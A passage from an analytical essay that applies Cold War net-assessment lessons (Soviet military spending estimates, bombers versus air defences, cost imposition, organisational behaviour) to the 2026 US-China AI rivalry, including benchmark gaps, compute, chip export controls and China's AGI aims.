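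The remaining dispute is partly over what counts as military spending and partly over the size of the Soviet economy. The Committee on the Present Danger argued that other estimates left out most military research, pensions and parts of the space programme. The price problem has no clean solution, because even a complete set of Soviet accounts would be in prices that officials had invented.

The relative size of the two military budgets also remained unresolved. SIPRI estimated that Moscow's actual military spending was far below Washington's, while Marshall and the CIA estimated that it was higher in the 1970s. Dollar pricing could explain some of that difference. Valuing Soviet conscripts at American soldiers' pay makes a huge conscript army look very expensive, though Moscow paid far less for it. Marshall still thought that, on balance, errors in the dollar estimates understated the Soviet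 effort.

### The United States and China in AI

AI analysts have far better data than the CIA had, but it is scattered. Epoch AI, a research institute, scores models on an index that combines many tests and estimates the compute used to train them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) is the most widely cited annual survey. Its figures on money, people and robots also appear in The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) and CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* (2026). The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), runs its own tests of Chinese models. The best sources for the most recent months are news reports, including China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) and The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

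| What it measures | United States | China | Date and source | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train one large model | Grok 4: about 5 × 10²⁶ operations | Qwen3-Max: about 1.5 × 10²⁵ | July and September 2025, Epoch AI | Both estimates are speculative, and neither covers the chips a country uses for experiments or customers |
| Supply of advanced chips | American firms design the leading chips, and Asian partners make most of them | Too few advanced chips at home, so labs rent Nvidia chips abroad | November 2026, The Business Times | A count by location misses rented and smuggled chips |
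| Electricity | Behind | Ahead on energy infrastructure | April 2026, Stanford HAI, via The Next Web | National capacity may be far from data centres, or useless without chips |
| Private AI investment | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 2025, Stanford HAI, via CIW | Leaves out Chinese state funds and differences in purchasing power |
| Movement of AI talent | Arrivals down 89% | No matching figure | Since 2017, Stanford HAI, via The Next Web | Tracks new arrivals, not the people already there |
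| Lag of the best Chinese models | Ahead throughout | 7 months behind on average, between 4 and 14 | 2023 to December 2025, Epoch AI | Covers only models that developers have released |
| Lag of one leading Chinese model | Ahead | DeepSeek V4 Pro: about 8 months behind | April 2026, CAISI | Depends on the choice of tests |
| User votes on the best model's answers | 1,503 points | 1,464 points | March 2026, Stanford HAI | Developers can tune models to please voters |
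| Overall performance gap | Ahead by about 3% | Behind by about 3% | October 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence, via China Daily | A percentage gives no idea of how long the gap takes to close |
| New industrial robots | About a ninth of China's rate | 54% of the world's installations | 2024, CIW and The Next Web | Many factory robots use little advanced AI |

The United States is far ahead on money and compute, modestly ahead on models, and behind on power and robots, so an advocate for almost any position could find a row to support it. Adding the rows into one score would repeat Train's mistake with the carriers.

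### Compute, money and people

Epoch AI's estimates imply that xAI's Grok 4 used over thirty times as much training compute as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Yet the two models scored 147.4 and 145.3 on Epoch's index, and the margin of error on Qwen3-Max's score was wide enough that either could be ahead. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 with roughly an eighth of Grok 4's compute. Training compute is an input, and developers differ greatly in how much capability they get from it. The same chips also serve customers and run experiments, so a country with more of them has advantages that a single model's score doesn't capture.

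It is also hard to say whose chips are whose. The Business Times mentions a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. Those chips would be listed under Malaysia in a census by country and might be listed under the data centre's operator in a census by owner, but neither census would list them under Alibaba, which was using them.

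People familiar with Moonshot AI told reporters in November 2026 that the company's major releases, normally six months apart, could slip to a year or more apart if it lost access to rented computing overseas. The sources are anonymous, and a Chinese lab might have reasons to exaggerate the damage from American rules. But if they are even partly right, any estimate of Chinese compute that counts only computing inside China is far too low.

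The investment figures give the United States a lead of 23 to one, which almost certainly overstates the difference in effort. They cover private money, and CIW notes that China's state guidance funds, which channel public money into favoured industries, complicate the comparison. The figures are also converted to dollars at market exchange rates, but engineers' salaries and new buildings usually cost less in China, so a dollar spent there buys more of both, though not more Nvidia chips. Answering Marshall's sizing question properly would mean pricing the Chinese programme item by item, as the CIA did with Soviet divisions, and would raise the same arguments over what each item is worth.

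The United States could keep the larger pool of researchers for years despite an 89 percent fall in arrivals, because the pool consists mostly of people who came earlier. The figure also doesn't show where the researchers who no longer come went instead. Counts of research output are little better for comparing the two countries. The Next Web reports that China files 69.7 percent of the world's AI patents, but according to CIW, American patents attract more than half of the later citations. This suggests that the average American patent matters more, or at least that other inventors notice it more.

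China Daily reports a newer figure for adoption than the robot counts. In the 30 days to 7 October 2026, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash handled about 85 trillion tokens, the small chunks of text that models process, on OpenRouter, a platform where developers can switch between models. It was the most-used model there, and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash came third. But OpenRouter's customers are the people most likely to shop around on price, and a bank that buys directly from OpenAI isn't counted in its totals. The figure is good evidence that developers like cheap Chinese models, but we can infer little from it about which country's economy uses AI more.

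### How a gap of three percent can be eight months

In its 2026 report, Stanford HAI concluded that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed". Within weeks, CAISI put DeepSeek's best model eight months behind. Both conclusions can be right, even though they describe roughly the same models.

Stanford's figure comes from Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. In March 2026 the best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese one 1,464, a gap of 39 points, which Stanford reports as 2.7 percent. On the usual chess scale, a 39-point gap means voters would prefer the American model about 56 times in 100. The percentage means very little, because the scale's zero is arbitrary. Subtracting 1,000 from every rating would leave the models no better or worse, but the gap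 would become 8.4 percent.

To convert a gap in points into a lag in months, an analyst needs to know how fast the leading models are improving. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the best models had gained about 14 points a year on its index since September 2024. Late in 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 and Qwen3-Max scored 145.3. The gap of 8.7 points is less than 6 percent of Gemini 3 Pro's score, but at 14 points a year it represents about seven and a half months of progress.

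Converting a gap in ability into months can mislead when the pace of progress changes. If the leader speeds up, a follower can cut its lag in months without getting any closer in ability. Epoch AI has also compared closed models with open-weight ones, whose developers publish the model for anyone to run. Since January 2026, the open models have trailed by 8 points on average, which Epoch counts as four months. At the older pace, 8 points would have been nearly seven months. Many of the best open models are Chinese, so the comparison is relevant to the rivalry, though it doesn't measure it directly.

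Saturation hides gaps in another way. When a test is nearly solved, the best models crowd together at the top, however different they are. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 show the effect:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| High-school mathematics contest (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 96% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set) | 79% | 46% |
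| Moving software between programming languages (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

To combine these results, CAISI borrowed a method from school testing. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), and chooses the values that best fit the results. On CAISI's reported scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 has about twelve times the odds of solving any task.

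If the DeepSeek model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time, a gap of 43 points. On an easier task that the DeepSeek model solves 90 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 should reach 99 percent, a gap of 9 points. The difference in ability is the same in both cases, so testing only on easier tasks makes China appear to have almost caught up.

CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag isn't definitive either. DeepSeek's own results put its model about level with American models that were two months old. CAISI committed to its tests in advance, which protects against picking the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. But some of those tests are secret, so outsiders can't check them, and CAISI is an agency of the United States, one of the two competitors. The estimate also depends on CAISI's choice to weight five fields equally, so that mathematics counts as much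 as hacking.

Stanford HAI acknowledges that the tests themselves can be unreliable. One review it cites found invalid questions in nine common benchmarks, at rates from 2 to 42 percent. Test questions sometimes appear in models' training data. Developers have also tested private variants of their models on Arena, and one analysis found that extra data from the site improves a model's standing there, so a high rating may partly reflect adaptation to the site.

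### What the lag in 2026 leaves out

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and within days different measures gave different results for how it compared with American models. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat the best American models at one kind of coding on Arena. It also ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in Arena's general text ratings. On that evidence, China was weeks behind. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) reported that K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose to publish, but beat the newer Claude Fable 5 on only 12. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 performed significantly below the latest leading models in hacking tests.

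Other estimates from the year fall between these. In July CAISI (2026) judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 similar overall to an OpenAI model from the previous December. A Mozilla report in September put the lag at four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. By late November the gap seemed to be widening, and *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) raised the possibility of a nine-month lag. Four to eight months is a fair range for released models in 2026, with shorter lags on popular tasks and longer ones on hard tasks that developers can't prepare for.

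All of these figures cover models that outsiders can test. A lab and its rival may each keep their best system private for months, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than the one in any public ranking. Marshall's analysts had less of this problem with Soviet submarines, because they knew roughly how many were at sea.

The lag also combines two sources of capability that an assessor would want to separate. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese capability into a home-grown part, from domestic chips, people and data, and a part derived from the United States through routes such as smuggled chips, distillation and espionage. A lab that learns by copying the leader can stay six months behind indefinitely, but it might slow down if the leader did. Today's lag doesn't show what the gap would look like if American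 companies paused, which is the question tilmanr and Schaeffer raise.

The next year may provide some evidence. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, and American labs have been getting better at preventing distillation. If Chinese models fall well behind during 2027, the derived part of their capability was probably large. It will be hard to tell which of the two measures caused the gap, since they arrived at about the same time.

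## Finding asymmetries and testing whether they can be used

By late 2026 the United States had more money and compute for AI than China, and China had more electricity and factory robots. Each of these differences is an advantage only if it lasts long enough to plan around, it affects the outcome, and the rival can't remove it without giving up too much. China's lead in electricity will probably last, but it does little for Chinese AI labs while they are short of chips. The American lead in private investment does affect the outcome, but Beijing could remove part of it with state money.

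Few differences pass all three tests. In July 1987 Weinberger's Competitive Strategies Initiative assigned fifteen people to look for Soviet weaknesses in a European war. According to Andre, they began with more than 100, narrowed the list to 38, decided that only 19 were of direct interest to the military, and ended with four proposals. The most ambitious proposal, for large offensives against the Soviets in several theatres at once, relied on nine Soviet weaknesses. A committee of intelligence chiefs later judged one of them valid, five conditional and three invalid.

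Soviet tactical commanders showed little initiative, but planning at higher headquarters was sophisticated and flexible. Some members of the task force had also overgeneralized at first, assuming that higher headquarters lacked initiative because tactical commanders did.

### American bombers and Soviet air defences

The most cited Cold War example is the contest between American bombers and Soviet air defences. Lepingwell (1988), in *Organizational and Bureaucratic Politics in Soviet Defense Decisionmaking*, counts over 9,000 Soviet surface-to-air missiles, some 2,200 interceptor aircraft and 10,000 radars. Air defences of this kind could not stop intercontinental ballistic missiles, so the United States began running down its own in the 1960s, while the Soviets kept modernising theirs.

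Marshall helped develop the usual explanation for the Soviets' heavy spending on air defence. He and his RAND colleague Joseph Loftus concluded that the German invasion of 1941 had left the Soviets predisposed to spend heavily on defending their territory (Balzer, 2024, *Knowing Your Enemy*). The Soviet Union also had a separate air defence service with a strong position in the military. Balzer puts air defence at 15 percent of Soviet military spending and quotes McNamara calling the effort "the greatest single military error in the world".

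If the Soviets would spend almost any amount to defend their airspace, the United States could make them continue spending by retaining its bombers. McNamara used this argument in January 1966 as part of the case for buying more bombers. The claim has since become stronger. Foreign Policy's *CSBA Strategists Explain How a Weapon Can Help You Win* (2012) reports a study by Krepinevich and two colleagues that credited the B-1 bomber with forcing the Soviets to invest in air defences "at the expense of offensive capabilities".

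The Soviet effort may not have been irrational. An American war plan of 1948 called for 133 atomic bombs in the first attack, followed over two years by 200 more and 250,000 tons of conventional bombs. Good air defences could have shot down many of the propeller-driven aircraft that would have carried them. Lepingwell finds that after the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, the Soviet General Staff gave the air defence force a larger role in conventional war, protecting supply lines and rear areas. He also finds bureaucratic failings, such as misreading the lessons of regional wars, but mostly in how the force carried out its orders. The money also bought some useful defences. RAND's *Soviet strategic air defense* judged that Soviet systems had good prospects of engaging low-flying bombers, as long as these weren't stealthy.

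It's even harder to show that American bombers caused the spending. Marshall's diagnosis counts against the claim, because a country that spends on air defence out of trauma and habit would have spent much of the money anyway. Schlesinger, then at RAND, doubted in general that either superpower reacted closely to what the other deployed.

There is some evidence of a direct response. The CIA's *US Supersonic Strategic Bombers and Air Defense* (1976) translates a secret 1962 Soviet article in which a military engineer assessed how well existing defences could deal with the B-58 and B-70 bombers. This one article shows only that Soviet officers were paying attention to US bombers, including the B-70, which never entered service.

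The B-1 probably doesn't explain the size of the Soviet air defence force. The bomber entered service in 1986, and the force was already the second-largest Soviet service by manpower in the early 1970s. Air defence also didn't visibly deprive the offensive forces of resources. By 1975, according to Balzer, the Soviets had 1,572 intercontinental missiles and 815 submarine-launched ones, against American ceilings of 1,054 and 656.

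The costs are uncertain too. Ekman (2014), in *Winning the Peace Through Cost Imposition*, compares an estimate of $120 billion for Soviet surface-to-air missiles with his own estimate of about $128 billion for buying the American bombers and their refuelling tankers. These figures don't give a ratio, because the Soviet one leaves out interceptors, radars and guns, and the American one leaves out crews, bases and later upgrades. Ekman, an Air Force colonel, found that nobody had done a detailed case study with Russian data, and called the bombers a qualified success. A fair guess is that the bombers influenced what kind of air defences the Soviets bought more than how much they spent.

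### What a cost exchange has to count

Cost imposition means acting to make a rival spend more than it otherwise would, or spend on less threatening things. Ekman became interested in it after losing an argument at the Pentagon, where he was comparing two fighter programmes. One was plainly better value, but a colleague said the worse one would "impose costs" on an adversary, and Ekman didn't know how to answer.

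He could have asked what the rival would have spent without the fighter. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the United States spends 10 on a weapon and its rival spends 40 on countering it. If the rival would have spent 25 of the 40 anyway, the weapon caused only 15 of the spending, and the ratio is 1.5 to one rather than four to one.

| Rival's total spending | What it would have spent anyway | Extra spending caused | Ratio to the 10 spent |
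|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 40 | 4 |
| 40 | 25 | 15 | 1.5 |
| 40 | 30 | 10 | 1 |
| 40 | 35 | 5 | 0.5 |

The result depends on the second column, which nobody can observe. Intelligence agencies can estimate the 40 by counting missiles, but the 25 is the figure for a world without the weapon. An advocate can always get a better ratio by assuming a number lower than 25.

The same correction applies to one's own side. If the United States would have spent 6 of its 10 for other reasons, the extra cost is only 4 and the ratio rises to 3.75. Supporters of the bombers can fairly make this point, because the aircraft had other uses, including conventional war.

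Even a correct ratio doesn't show who gained. In *The Strategy of Inflicting Costs*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1967) concluded that an enemy's costs benefit you only because they take resources away from some other part of the contest. The United States gained if the Soviets paid for radars by building fewer missiles, but it gained nothing militarily if they paid by heating fewer homes. Americans might well prefer that Soviet families stayed warm.

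For the same reason, an assessor needs a way to convert one side's costs into the other's, and market prices and shares of national output don't automatically provide one. A rival that draws an extra 15 units of resources from idle factories may lose less than a country that draws 10 from its best laboratories.

Schelling also argues that a weapon can be a good purchase even if the enemy fully counters it. He is answering a common joke that nobody refuses a hundred-dollar bulletproof vest because the bullet costs five cents. His reply is that the person who bought the bullet has forced someone to spend a hundred dollars, and has done well even if he never hurts anyone.

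Historians tend to collect successful cases. One that Ekman mentions, the British battleship *Dreadnought* of 1906, was expensive for both countries involved. It supposedly imposed heavy costs on Germany by making existing fleets obsolete, and Germany did have to redesign the Kiel Canal to fit bigger ships. But Britain had the most old ships to lose and retired 150 of them, and its new ships cost up to 30 percent more than the previous class. At least one assessment found the two countries devoted equivalent resources to modernising their navies.

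Competitors can also impose costs on the United States. By December 2012 China had deployed more than 1,100 short-range ballistic missiles opposite Taiwan. An American THAAD battery, which shoots down such missiles, cost about $800 million and protected a small area. Ekman thought the United States could not afford to defend every important base this way and recommended cheaper measures, such as hardened shelters, spare runways and faster repairs.

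### Three moves and six kinds of leverage

The Competitive Strategies Initiative was meant to make this kind of reasoning routine. Before recommending an action, its planners were supposed to work through at least three moves: the American action, the Soviet response, and the American counter-response.

Andre illustrates the need for this with the American decision to put several warheads on each intercontinental missile, which looked like a cheap way to multiply the force. The Soviets had larger missiles, so once they copied the idea they could fit more warheads on each one than the Americans could.

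The planners recognised six ways to gain leverage over an opponent:

- Lead him to move resources into less threatening forces or doctrine.
- Encourage him to keep forces that are easy to defeat.
- Make his existing forces obsolete, so that he has to pay to replace them.
- Build up areas of lasting military skill, and so shape the competition.
- Surprise him with new capabilities, and so shift its focus.
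- Make him doubt that an important part of his military would work.

If the usual account is right, the bomber case is an example of the first. Frank Carlucci, who succeeded Weinberger, said the aim was to get the most from American resources and influence how Moscow used its own, not to bankrupt the Soviet Union. That goal is more modest than many later accounts of the Cold War suggest, and it fits Schelling's logic better.

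The first task force had 90 days and spent most of them on its opening moves. Andre thinks its real planning horizon was closer to five years than fifteen. Its proposals included NATO attacks on Soviet airfields with unmanned aircraft and missiles, and strikes with long-range weapons on armoured forces far behind the front.

### How the Pentagon tested the proposals

In March 1988 a War Game Committee began a six-month test of the task force's ideas. The committee used two computer models of combat and two political-military exercises that included a Red team of Soviet specialists. It concluded that the proposals would strengthen deterrence. The Heritage Foundation's *The Competitive Strategies Concept* made a bolder claim to the public, that NATO could have forces far more capable of withstanding a Warsaw Pact assault by the mid-1990s.

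The simulations couldn't support much confidence. The baseline runs used NATO's existing equipment and ways of fighting, while the comparison runs changed both, so when NATO did better with new equipment, nobody could tell which change was responsible. The staff of the Joint Chiefs pointed this out, though Andre thought the result also suggested that the new ways of fighting might help even with old equipment. NATO also never had to give anything up in the simulations to pay for its new weapons, and most of the secret programmes that might have mattered were left out.

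The Pentagon's programme analysis office designed a second round of simulations, with a budget of $600,000, to fix some of these problems. The first phase would measure what each package of weapons contributed and how much the results varied, and the second would add Soviet countermeasures. The first phase was well along by June 1989, but the head of the office then stopped the work before the second phase began, because interest in the Initiative had faded.

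The Joint Staff did consider Soviet reactions in its own review, finished in December 1989. It saw merit in some of the ideas but had serious reservations about whether the country could afford the weapons or produce them in time.

In 1990 Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, published *Computer Simulations Did Not Clearly Validate Competitive Strategies*. They had examined only the overall design of the simulations, so their report doesn't show that the strategies would fail. Andre complains that they raised no major problem that the people involved hadn't already noticed. He worked for a contractor that the Pentagon paid to develop methods for this kind of planning, which gave him some reason to defend it, though he had also written a critique of the committee's report. He also concedes the auditors' main point, since the insiders agreed that their evidence was incomplete.

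The Initiative, the best-documented attempt to test competitive strategies, ended without a clear answer. It does not prove that planners can reliably predict a rival's response and benefit from it, though the method may still be a good way to organise an argument.

### Chip export controls as a three-move game

The United States made its first move in October 2022, when it restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of equipment for making them. The asymmetry looked strong because only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and it cannot sell them to China.

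The bombers were supposed to tempt the Soviets into spending on something harmless. The controls instead deny China something it wants, and any cost they impose comes from the effort to replace it.

China has responded in several ways at once. The slowest is to make chips at home, where factories still can't produce enough good ones. A quicker way is to get foreign chips anyway, by smuggling them or by renting them in data centres abroad, as Alibaba reportedly did in Malaysia.

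Chinese labs have also learned to get more out of limited compute. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s, chips that Nvidia had slowed to comply with the first American export controls. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max nearly matched Grok 4 with far less compute. The controls gave Chinese engineers a strong reason to economise, though they would have had some reason anyway, since compute is expensive everywhere.

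Distillation gets around the controls most directly. A lab still needs chips to train on a stronger model's outputs, but far fewer than it would need to develop the same abilities independently. The copier also spends less, because the American developer pays for the original research and its rival pays only for a large number of questions and answers. The controls may have made distillation more attractive, because a lab that is short of compute gains the most from copying another lab's results.

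Washington responded by extending the ban to the H800 in October 2023. It loosened the rules in December 2025 by allowing some Nvidia sales, then tightened them again in November 2026 by restricting the use of overseas data centres. American labs have meanwhile become better at blocking distillation.

Switching between selling chips to Chinese developers and withholding them gives Chinese chipmakers a reason to expand without reliably denying chips to Chinese labs. Selling is meant to keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia and take customers away from Chinese chipmakers, while withholding is meant to slow Chinese labs now.

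People who think the controls preserve the American lead can point to how much Chinese labs have relied on foreign computing. People familiar with Moonshot expected its releases to slow down without rented chips, and if they were right, the constraint is serious. By November 2026 the Chinese lag also seemed to be growing. On this reading, the controls had gaps for years, and the American lead should widen as the United States closes them.

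Others share Chan's worry that the controls are speeding up Chinese self-reliance. Every chip Nvidia can't sell in China is a potential order for a Chinese manufacturer, and manufacturers improve by filling orders. If China eventually makes competitive chips in quantity, the United States will have lost both the market and the ability to cut off supply.

Defenders of the controls note that Beijing was investing in chips years earlier, so the controls didn't create its ambition. That is a good reply to critics who blame the controls for the whole Chinese chip industry, but it also means that defenders can't count all of China's chip spending as a cost of the controls. Much of that spending, like the 25 in the invented example, would have happened anyway.

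It also matters what the rival spends its money on. The first item on the Pentagon's list was to steer a rival toward less threatening things, such as Soviet missile batteries on the Arctic coast that couldn't attack the United States. A Chinese chip factory can supply labs, exporters and weapons makers for decades, and it would remove the asymmetry that the controls depend on. By the Pentagon's standard, this is a poor outcome even if the factory costs China a great deal.

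For 2026, the evidence favours the view that the controls have slowed Chinese labs. The labs are short of advanced chips and have gone to considerable trouble to find more. The self-reliance argument is mainly about the 2030s, so today's shortage neither confirms nor refutes it. The clearest early sign that it is right would be a rise in the share of leading Chinese models trained on Chinese chips. If the shortage persists and American labs also block distillation, the controls will look much better than their critics expect.

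### The risk of escalation

A rival under growing pressure can also turn to war. Schelling points out that even a contest of economic ruin is not zero-sum, because war is an alternative to being ruined slowly. A government that expects to keep falling behind may threaten war to win concessions, or start one because it thinks its position will never be better than it is now.

Cost imposition can also push a rival toward more dangerous forces. Schelling imagines an opponent with a fixed budget who can buy many missiles and crowd them onto a few sites, or buy fewer and spread them out. Crowding gives him more missiles for a first strike but makes them less likely to survive if he is attacked first. An American weapon that made dispersal more expensive might therefore leave him with missiles that he had to fire early or lose, even if it looked like a success when the two sides' costs were compared.

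Making an opponent doubt his own forces, one of the Initiative's six aims, has the same drawback. Andre reports scores of worried or hostile articles about the Initiative in the Soviet press between late 1987 and the winter of 1988. He took them as a sign that the programme had found real weaknesses, but they could equally have been a warning that Moscow saw the programme as preparation for an attack.

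The most obvious danger of chip controls concerns Taiwan, where most of the leading chips are made. A war that wrecked the island's factories would hurt any country that could buy from them. The more completely the United States cuts China off from those chips, the less China has to lose by destroying the factories. China would still have other reasons to leave them alone, since it would suffer heavy losses in lives and trade in such a war, and it also imports many ordinary chips from Taiwan.

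## Reading the rival as a set of organisations

Planning several moves ahead requires a guess about how the rival will respond. Andrew Marshall spent much of his time at RAND arguing against the common habit of making that guess by asking what one would do in the rival's place. He thought a government was a collection of services, ministries and factories with their own budgets, careers and routines, and that it often did things no single planner would have chosen.

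### Where the Soviets kept their bombers

Early in the Cold War, RAND analysts had to estimate where the Soviet Union would base its long-range bombers, with little information to go on. According to a Washington Free Beacon review of a biography of Marshall, they put themselves in the Soviets' place and chose the interior of the country, where American bombers would have trouble reaching the aircraft.

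RAND treated American bases in much the same way. In *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954) weighed each base's distance from its targets and supplies against its distance from the points where an enemy could attack it.

RAND expected the Soviets to move their bomber bases inland as the growing range of their aircraft made this possible, but they didn't. The reviewer blames bureaucratic inertia. An American planner who trusted the forecast would have thought the bombers much harder to destroy on the ground than they were.

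### What Marshall and Loftus found

Joseph Loftus had worked on target intelligence for the Air Force before he joined RAND. He and Marshall reconstructed how Soviet forces had developed from the end of the Second World War to the early 1960s. In *Problems of Estimating Military Power*, Marshall (1966) concluded that the existing explanations of Soviet choices were substantially wrong. Analysts usually assumed that Soviet leaders had a particular doctrine or goal and deduced the weapons from it. They also assumed that the bureaucracy carried out orders with little resistance.

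Predicting Soviet forces from published doctrine would have failed both in Stalin's last years and after his death. In his last years, Soviet military journals contained almost no new thinking about doctrine, yet the Soviets started their atomic and missile programmes and gave air defence high priority. After he died, officers debated doctrine at length, but the forces changed very little.

Marshall's best example is a Soviet tank marshal who, in the 1960s, opposed spending on rockets at the expense of conventional forces. American analysts treated such men as conservatives in an intellectual debate. Marshall thought he was probably speaking for the Tank Forces, which stood to lose money. If so, his successor would probably make the same argument, whereas one based on personal opinion might end when he retired.

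From research on business firms, Marshall took three reasons why large organisations make poor choices:

- Leaders choose from the few options that lower levels have prepared, and may take the first acceptable one.
- Organisations avoid uncertainty. A military that finds it hard to calculate what it needs may simply copy its rival, buying bombers because the rival has bought bombers.
- They draw general lessons from one very good or very bad experience, and then dismiss other options as impossible.

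Even professional analysts found it hard to imagine forces as inefficient as real ones. In a RAND planning game, the players on both sides scrapped old weapons quickly. They also spent more of their budgets on research and new equipment, and less on personnel and upkeep, than real governments did.

Marshall admitted he had no good replacement for the model of a single rational planner. Most of a military budget funds existing programmes, so an analyst can forecast four or five years ahead by assuming those programmes will continue. Marshall thought forecasting further ahead required an understanding of military organisations that nobody yet had.

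Organisational explanations are also hard to test. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* describes a 1955 American forecast that the Soviets would have nearly 800 heavy bombers by 1960. The Soviets never built that fleet, and they were slow to build intercontinental missiles too. Graham Allison, then a doctoral student working with RAND, attributed their early nuclear inferiority to the power of the Ground Forces, which controlled the missiles at first and cared more about war in Europe.

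But the Soviet economy was weak, and Balzer notes that the first Soviet intercontinental missile was so poorly suited to its purpose that Moscow cut the programme short. A rational planner might also have waited. The bomber bases are slightly better evidence of inertia, though new airfields would have cost money. Almost any large government contains some group that wanted whatever happened, so an organisational explanation is much more convincing if the analyst writes it down before the event.

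### What Soviet officials said afterwards

After the Cold War ended, Marshall's office could check American assumptions about the Soviet Union with former Soviet officials. It sponsored a study by the contractor BDM, *Soviet Intentions, 1965-1985*, which appeared in 1995. Burr and Savranskaya (2009) published the study's two volumes with a commentary in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*.

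The second volume contains testimony from 21 people on the Soviet side. One was Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, a former chief of the General Staff. The others include several generals, military analysts, and officials from the missile industry and the Communist Party department that oversaw it. BDM also interviewed seven Americans, including Marshall and the former defense secretaries James Schlesinger and Harold Brown. The researchers compared the Soviet answers mainly with official and semi-official American interpretations from the Cold War.

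*Soviet Intentions 1965–1985* concluded that American analysts had tended to overestimate Soviet aggressiveness and underestimate how much the fear of nuclear war restrained Soviet leaders. A Soviet general described a 1972 exercise in which briefers told the leadership that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and destroy 85 percent of the country's industry. When Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, had to push a button, he trembled and asked his defence minister whether this was definitely an exercise.

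BDM also found that the Americans had underestimated the defence industry's influence. Interviewees described design bureaus competing to build different missiles for the same mission, which helped explain a large missile force that had looked like evidence of aggressive intentions. Factories delivered more weapons than the armed services had requested, and industry officials resisted cuts because workers would lose their jobs. After a severe stroke in January 1976, Brezhnev left much of the decision-making on strategic weapons to the missile builders. When Dmitri Ustinov, who came from the defence industry, became defence minister, General Makhmut Gareev thought the armed forces had "been taken over by the enemy".

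Some American errors understated the danger. US officials came to play down the chance that the Soviets would strike first if they saw an attack coming, but Soviet leaders kept that option open for years. BDM also agreed with the common American view that Moscow wanted nuclear superiority.

The Soviets made a similar mistake about the United States. Satellite photographs showed that American missile silos had little overhead protection and stood close together. Since the missiles looked unlikely to survive an attack, the high command concluded that the Americans meant to fire them first. It was deducing intentions from hardware, the kind of reasoning Marshall had criticised at RAND. The fear had some basis, however, because American war plans included a pre-emptive strike if intelligence showed that a Soviet attack was coming.

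The interviews have weaknesses. BDM acknowledged that people forget and remember selectively. Two men, the doctrine adviser Andrian Danilevich and the analyst Vitalii Tsygichko, account for nearly half the pages of testimony. The witnesses also contradicted each other. Danilevich said the Soviets had stopped developing an automatic system for launching a retaliatory strike because it was too dangerous. Several others said the Soviets had deployed it for use in a crisis. Officers such as Gareev also had a reason to blame industry for an arms race that had gone badly.

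The American interviewees mostly agreed that the Soviets had been cautious and had not believed a nuclear war could be won. Either some senior officials had understood this at the time, or hindsight had led the interviewees to remember their earlier views as more accurate than they were.

Marshall had reservations too. In a memorandum of 22 September 1995, he noted that the study's director, John Hines, had left BDM before finishing the report, and said he was not entirely satisfied with the findings. Burr and Savranskaya think he doubted that the defence industry had determined the size of Soviet forces. That doubt would be consistent with his decades of advice to study Soviet organisations, because his 1966 paper described many groups competing for resources. Treating the arms industry as all-powerful would again explain Soviet forces as the choice of a single calculating decision-maker.

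### Whether China is seeking AGI

An assessor following Marshall would ask which Chinese organisations want AGI and what those organisations control. American debates about whether China wants AGI tend to treat the country as a single actor.

In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a House committee on 16 April that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI. He said they wanted to use AI in manufacturing, health care, science and government services, as set out in the 2017 national AI plan and the more recent AI Plus programme. He acknowledged that some companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, talked about achieving AGI.

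Chan attributed this focus partly to policy and partly to a shortage of chips and capital. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, or roughly $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, an average of more than $160 billion each. A government that lacks the resources to race to AGI may behave much like one that doesn't want to, and the difference might show only if China got many more chips.

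The Jamestown Foundation's October 2025 article *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues the opposite. It cites local AGI programmes in Beijing and several provinces since 2020, a June 2025 meeting at the industry ministry, and the government's August 2025 AI Plus plan, which it interprets as making AGI part of national modernisation. In this account, Beijing sees frontier research and everyday use as supporting each other, so it doesn't have to choose between them.

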